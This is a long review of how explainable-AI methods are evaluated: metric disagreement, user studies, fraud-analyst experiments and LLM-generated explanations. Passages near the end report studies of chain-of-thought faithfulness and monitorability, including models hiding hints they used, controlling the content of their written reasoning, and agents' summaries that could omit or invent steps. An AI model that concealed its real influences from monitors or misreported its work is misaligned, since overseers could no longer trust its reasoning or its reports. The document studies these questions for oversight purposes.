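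Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces the methods scored. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole regions, ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while the rankings from two gradient methods that scored single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

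Agreement figures can also be misleadingly high. One dataset had only seven inputs, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three inputs, so feature agreement could not fall below 60%.

Explanation methods also disagree in working systems. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on an online retailer's fraud model, where each explanation listed six of 111 inputs. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution tool for models made of decision trees, shared 53% of their listed inputs on average. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%, or between one and two of the six.

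To find out how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. When SHAP and another method disagreed, participants chose SHAP about two thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky for a developer looking for faults, because an explanation that reveals the model's use of a false cue will look wrong.

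Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method; five described no way of resolving the disagreement; and two suggested a metric such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of the 14.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Developers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

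### Whether better scores mean better understanding

Baer and colleagues summarise three studies of images that tested whether metrics predict how well people use explanations. If they did, developers could choose the method with the best score. A team led by Nguyen (not the one that reviewed 3D printing) found no relationship between metric scores and how well people and AI classified images together. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's outputs from its heatmaps. They found no clear link between how well people did and how faithful the heatmaps were, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful ones. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods and found that which one came out best depended on whether they used metrics, people's ratings or people's performance.

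These results are weaker evidence against metrics than they seem. The methods' heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, and the methods often had similar scores. People could sometimes solve the task by recognising the object, whatever the heatmap showed.

Baer and colleagues tried to remove these problems by setting the accuracy of the explanations themselves. They showed 200 people wiggly lines that resembled sensor signals. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look. For one group it covered the right stretch exactly, and for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was right. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more:

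| Share of heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would get 50%. People did clearly worse at 70% than at 100%, but going down to 55% made little further difference. The result for 85% was inconclusive, with plausible effects ranging from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of two compared with a perfect heatmap.

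A developer who improved a method from 55% to 70% on this scale could publish a better score without helping anyone. Even among the 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps, only 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, and many others scored close to chance. Only 14 could describe the peaks or valleys that the AI used.

The experiment used no real AI, and its participants were graduates recruited online. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment did not test whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The 70% level is also not a pass mark for other metrics, because a deletion score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the heatmap is in the right place.

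### How often researchers test explanations with people

Three reviews of the literature give very different impressions of how common such tests are, mainly because they counted different papers:

| Review | Papers counted | How they were chosen | Papers with user studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | 18,254 | Words about explainable AI in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Pičulin and colleagues, 2025 | 607 | Explainable AI papers that contain a user study | 100%, by design |
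| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | 617 | Papers on explainability at three machine-learning conferences | 11% |

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* reports the most striking figure, but its evidence is the weakest. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation" and found 253 papers. They confirmed that 128 of the 237 on-topic papers (54%) had tested an explanation method with people. The search missed papers that mentioned their participants only in the main text. It would also have missed papers whose abstracts used only the phrase "user study", which was not a search term.

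The second review suggests that the first missed many user studies. If all 607 of its papers were among the 18,254, the share with user studies would be at least 3.3%. *Position*, by Pičulin and colleagues, focuses more on quality in its abstract. Most of the user studies they examined had no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison, and the participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real use. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 170 of 206 peer-reviewed papers gave no reason for their sample size.

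The third review is a 2026 paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, also titled *Position*. Its figure is 11%, whereas 56% of the papers it reviewed claimed to have tested faithfulness. It covers conferences where researchers mostly present new methods, but not conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

A language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about what they claimed. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. If it wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers, it could report user studies in about 11% of papers even if there were none. However, the checks covered various questions, and a user study is probably easier to recognise than a claim about theory. The figures also count what papers claim, so a paper that tested faithfulness badly still counts towards the 56%.

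None of these percentages shows how often companies test explanations with their own staff, since companies seldom publish such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations, but 24 of them worked at universities and only six in industry. Respondents could give several answers:

| Answer | Share of 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 52.9% |
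| Chose a method because of rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into existing work | 38.2% |
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

Three quarters found explanations helpful, even though many could not check their quality. This may be partly because about half were debugging models. If an explanation leads a developer to a mislabelled column, the developer can check the column directly, so the explanation is useful whatever its faithfulness score. More than half also wanted explanations to increase trust, and a wrong but convincing explanation could seem just as helpful for that. Five of the 34 had not checked their explanations but assumed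 they were correct because they matched expectations. People who like explanations may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

### What three fraud analysts did with explanations

Jessica Hullman complains that researchers now test explanations against every general criterion they can think of, without considering how anyone will use the explanations. Two experiments in fraud detection instead started with the job the explanations were meant to support.

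An online retailer's AI model scored each order for fraud risk. The system automatically approved low-risk orders and rejected high-risk ones, and it sent many of those in between to analysts. In both experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed past orders whose outcomes the researchers knew.

In the first, Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts more information in each of three stages:

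| Information shown | Orders | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and model score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation | 300 for each of three methods | 56.5% to 59.7% | 43.0 to 50.3 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to barely above chance, which was 50% because half the orders were fraudulent. Adding explanations appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

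Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate among reviewed orders, about 15%, and let analysts refer doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money:

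regret = (money lost through wrong decisions) / (money earned if every decision were right)

The values came from data and conversations with the analysts. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, counting penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine order costs 0.8 times its price, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). A genuine order that goes through is worth four times its price, including future business.

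Suppose two analysts each review ten $100 orders, two of them fraudulent, and each gets nine right, for an accuracy of 90%. One analyst's mistake is blocking a genuine order, which loses $80 of a possible $3,200, a regret of 2.5%. The other's is approving a fraudulent order, which loses $300, a regret of 9.4%.

Each condition had 500 orders. Two conditions used placebo explanations, either random ones that named inputs picked by chance or irrelevant ones that named details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

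| Information shown | Regret | Average time | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds | 83.2% |
| With random explanation | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds | 81.2% |

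The score again saved time, an average of 28 seconds per order. About 22 of those seconds came from cutting referrals, which added ten minutes each, from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders. Adding explanations slowed the analysts and undid some of that saving, but did not significantly change regret. Placebo explanations did about as well as real ones.

LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret. Those differences could be due to chance, but accuracy is still a poor target here. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any of the seven conditions in the table. If fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average price, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, also higher than in any of them.

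The analysts' opinions would have led the retailer to a different conclusion. They felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, and they rated the information more highly with LIME. They also rated the placebo explanations poorly, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

These experiments are much closer to real work than most, but they included only three analysts. The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanation panel. Each condition also had only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts detected 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, and even that gap was not statistically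 significant. The results give no reason to expect a benefit, but they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts suggested more useful additions. They wanted to know how the highlighted details compared with the company's past decisions, and they wanted the screen to show the relevant details first so they would not have to search the whole order.

A plant that tests a display on recorded alarms could likewise keep the alarms in their usual proportions, count the cost of missed failures and needless stops, and include a placebo group. Some operators would see the explanation for the alarm in front of them, while the placebo group would unknowingly see one from a different alarm. If both groups did equally well, the content of the explanations would not be helping.

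### Metrics as a first filter

Few organisations can test every design this way. A plant that wanted six operators to try each of eight explanation displays, with nobody trying two, would need 48 operators. Eliminating five displays by computer first would reduce that to 18. In an article on AIhub, a website where researchers describe their work, a team that runs user studies also calls for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations.

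Metrics are best at detecting clear failures. In a randomisation test, a developer scrambles the model's internal settings and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have been describing the model. Random explanations like those in the fraud experiment would fail a deletion test, so they could be rejected without taking up an analyst's time. Baer and colleagues' results also support discarding very inaccurate explanations, since people learned almost nothing from them.

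Using a metric to choose the best explanation is riskier. SHAP and LIME would normally beat a random explanation on faithfulness, but they did not help the fraud analysts more than a random one did. A faithfulness test can even rule out a useful design. In the AIhub study on matching submitted papers with suitable reviewers, the best display highlighted sentences in the paper that resembled the reviewer's own work. People did better with it than with an explanation of the model or with no explanation. The display did not describe the model at all, so faithfulness to the model would be the wrong test for it.

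Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking whether a metric predicts performance on a particular task before relying on it. A plant could test displays with operators, calculate the metric for each display, and see whether the metric ranks them in the same order as the operators' performance. It would need more than a handful of displays, because the rankings would match by luck one time in six with three displays and one time in 24 with four. A metric that worked for pump alarms would also need a new check before anyone used it for loan refusals.

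Metrics are also useful after a display has passed a test with operators. Whenever the developers retrain the model, they can recompute the explanations for a fixed set of old alarms. If the top-ranked sensor has changed for a third of those alarms, operators would no longer see the explanations that the plant tested, so the plant should repeat the test before releasing the update.

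## Explanations written by language models

A language model could reduce the work of tailoring explanations by writing each one on request and answering follow-up questions. Often another model makes the prediction and the language model puts that model's Shapley values into words, so a reader can check the text against those values. In other systems, the language model produces the answer itself and then explains it, and the reader has nothing comparable to check the explanation against.

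### From Shapley values to a sentence

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe an early system for putting attributions into words. Applied to the pump, it would work as follows:

1. The pump model estimates a 60% risk of failure.
2. SHAP divides the 50-point rise above an ordinary day between the two inputs.
3. Ordinary software lists the largest contributions, here (temperature, high, +30) and (vibration, high, +20), and adds a line about what the model predicts.
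4. A language model turns the list into a sentence.

A faithful sentence would be "Compared with an ordinary day, high temperature adds 30 points to the estimated risk and high vibration adds 20." The language model might instead write "Overheating caused the fault". The list doesn't support that claim, because there may be no fault, and if there is one, it could have caused the heat. The claim also omits vibration, without which there would have been no alarm.

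Errors can enter before the language model writes anything. The Shapley values hide the interaction between the two readings. Explingo's list also omits the baseline, so the language model isn't given the value that "+30" is measured from. One of Explingo's sample texts reads "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space", but SHAP had explained the predicted price, not the real one. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) lists this confusion of attribution with cause among the known risks of such texts.

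Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,197 explanations and then grade them. With the simplest instructions, the explanations scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 0.9 for conciseness. Adding one hand-written example of the desired style raised conciseness to 3.7 and lowered accuracy to 3.3. Grading errors may explain part of the drop in accuracy. In later tests, the grader marked every explanation about one set of computer files as inaccurate, possibly because it could not check words such as "larger". The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

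### Reasons that point the wrong way

The most damaging errors reverse the direction of a factor's effect. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the two smallest language models got the direction right only 71% to 76% of the time. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a favourable factor as a reason for an unfavourable decision. For a third of the students in one dataset, all three leading factors favoured a pass, but two models described favourable factors as risks. The models seem to have written reasons that fitted the decision instead of the reasons they were given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mostly handled such cases correctly.

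*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a language model's explanation that attributed a borrower's high risk partly to income, age and the purpose of the loan, although all three had lowered the estimate. The explanation was right about only one of the four factors it named. If a US lender copied it into a refusal letter, the lender would break the rule that reasons must be accurate, and the applicant might try to fix something that had counted in their favour. This is a single case, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

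Software can catch many of these mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. It would catch the reversed reasons in the lending example. But it could pass "Overheating caused the fault", because temperature has the highest rank and raises the estimate. A plant would also have to restrict the wording, for example by requiring "adds to the estimated risk" instead of "caused".

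The language model should not calculate the attributions itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested this on credit-risk models and found that the explanations generally matched the reference attributions poorly unless the language models were given the correct ranking.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

TalkToModel, an early conversational system, uses a language model only to translate a user's question into a command (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*). Ordinary software runs the command, and fixed templates turn the result into a reply. The language model can therefore mistranslate a question, but it cannot introduce made-up numbers into the answer. The best version translated between 64% and 77% of test questions exactly, depending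 on the dataset.

The researchers asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a standard dashboard. The healthcare workers got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and about 49% with the dashboard. With TalkToModel, they attempted 86% of the questions and got 92% of those right. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The machine-learning group got every question it attempted right with TalkToModel, compared with 62.5% with the dashboard.

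This is good evidence that conversation helps people look things up. But the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, had definite answers, and nobody had to decide whether to believe the prediction. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' dashboard errors came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, so a better dashboard might have narrowed the gap.

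*Explainability Assistant* (2026) extends this approach to forecasts of buildings' energy use, which facility managers currently have little way to check. Its evaluation used automatic measures and feedback from stakeholders. When *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared the assistant with a dashboard, the researchers excluded five of the ten participants during quality control, which left too few for firm conclusions.

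### Loan decisions with a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation improves decisions by asking 306 online participants to judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. One group saw only the prediction. Three others could also explore SHAP values, counterfactuals and other explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat or a chat run by GPT-4. A fifth group, left out of the table, used a variant of the scripted chat and got results similar to those of the original scripted chat group.

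| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time for the study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. All the explanations made people agree with the AI more often, and people who chatted with GPT-4 were the most likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This is clear over-reliance, but the AI was right 70% of the time, so each person saw only about three wrong predictions. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the rest of the experiment.

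The paper's abstract reports that conversation improved understanding, but the planned test did not support this claim. The researchers also compared the factors people named as most important to their decisions with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations, even though SHAP was available in the chat.

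Earlier results looked better because they measured how convincing and understandable the explanations were. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), over 90% of a general audience found SHAP-based stories convincing. In a credit-scoring task, people also answered comprehension questions correctly more often with the stories than with SHAP values alone. A convincing story is useful if the prediction is right, but *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) points out that studies often don't show that such stories help people detect the AI's errors.

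Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether explanations of household electricity forecasts help their readers. Well-written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made unreliable forecasts on unusual inputs harder to spot. However, the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not apply to people.

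### When a language model explains its own answer

The reasons a language model gives for an answer do not necessarily describe how it reached that answer. The model computes each word from billions of numerical settings, and none of that computation is in words. When a user asks for reasons, the model generates more text in the same way, and that text can sound plausible whether or not it is accurate.

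Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since the answer can depend on these steps, they are better evidence of how the model reached it than reasons written afterwards. But the model may also use something it does not mention. Suppose a plant operator asks a language model whether to stop a pump, and mentions that the shift manager wants to keep it running. The model might recommend waiting because of that remark, while writing only about the temperature in its reasoning.

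Researchers can test for this by asking the same question with and without the remark. If the model answers "wait" only when the remark is included, the remark made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, with hints about the answers to exam-style questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old.

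*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, combines tests of this kind with others that examine how a model solves a task and what its output is like. It measures monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm. It reports that the leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than a complete explanation, because reasoning that exposes a forbidden shortcut can still omit most of what affected the answer.

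Visible reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, used two indirect measures: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control over the written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed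 less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

Training might also reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The method is still experimental, and a bank or plant cannot yet ask for it when buying a model.

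*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omitted their reasoning by default. An operator could therefore be reading a summary of reasoning that was itself incomplete.

### Whether a model's own reasons help people

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such explanations with 320 people. GPT-4o predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass, and was right about 70% of the time. Participants saw its prediction alone or with one of three explanations, ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than without one, and much of the increase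 with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants were shown the correct answer after every case, but this feedback did not produce the benefit that Berger and colleagues' analysis might suggest.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) found that a language model's explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25% on questions about whom or what to trust. But an explanation that justifies an answer usually reveals it, so the volunteers may have benefited more from the model's answer than from its reasons.

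Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared language models' explanations of suspicious computer activity with descriptions of the real attacks. Average scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5. A security analyst can follow up a correctly named malicious file even if the model flagged the activity for another reason. The scores cover only attacks that the models detected correctly, so they do not measure how convincing the explanations of false alarms were.

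### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent carries out a series of steps, such as searching records, running calculations and drafting orders. A fluent paragraph at the end is a poor explanation of this work, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the agent looked up the flow rate of the wrong pump, its diagnosis could be perfectly logical and still wrong. In an invented example, an agent investigating the pump alarm could leave this record:

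| Step | What the record contains | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm | Pump number, both readings and their times | Compare them with the control system |
| Look up the flow | Flow at half its usual level, with a link to the data | Open the same graph |
| Search the maintenance log | Entry showing that a fitter replaced the vibration sensor yesterday | Open the entry |
| Suggest causes | Outlet valve nearly closed, or sensor badly mounted | Inspect the valve and take a handheld reading |
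| Draft a work order | The order and the name of the person who must approve it | Review it before approval |

The software that runs the agent should record the searches and results, because a language model's own summary could omit a step or describe one that never happened. The record would not prove why the agent listed the valve first, but the operator can check the valve without knowing that.

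*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a system used in maintenance departments, where staff preferred explanations organised around "why" and "what next" to raw alerts. The system's developers found that carefully selected evidence and fixed rules mattered more than the choice of language model. Lists of the known ways each component can fail helped rule out implausible causes.

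*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes analysts looking for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The analysts found SHAP charts slow to interpret and said they formed a first hypothesis more quickly with written summaries. The paper does not report measured times or error rates.

Ratings may also fail to reveal missing sources. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026), five maintenance engineers accepted 82% of a language model's recommendations across 20 incidents and rated their usefulness at 4.1 out of 5. One recommendation for a boiler predicted four to six hours of downtime without giving a source for the estimate. The acceptance rate does not measure how many recommendations were right.

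Workers on shift need a short version of long records. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a manufacturing evaluation in which participants wanted a brief summary first and optional detail after it. Unexplained technical terms sometimes confused workers, while developers gave higher and more consistent ratings.

Other designs are still proposals. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) would restrict a language model to supplied evidence about a fraud score and check its text with fixed rules. A US bank might find this useful, since the current model-risk guidance excludes generative AI. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) presents a chat assistant that tells readers when they have inferred too much from an explanation and shows them a different one that answers their question. It could correct an operator who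 took "temperature 30" as proof of overheating.

None of these reports from working systems measures whether people catch an agent's mistakes. A plant could test this by inserting errors into recorded jobs, such as a flow reading from the wrong pump. Half of its engineers would get only the agent's summary, and the other half would also get the full record. The plant would then compare how many errors each group found and how long it took.
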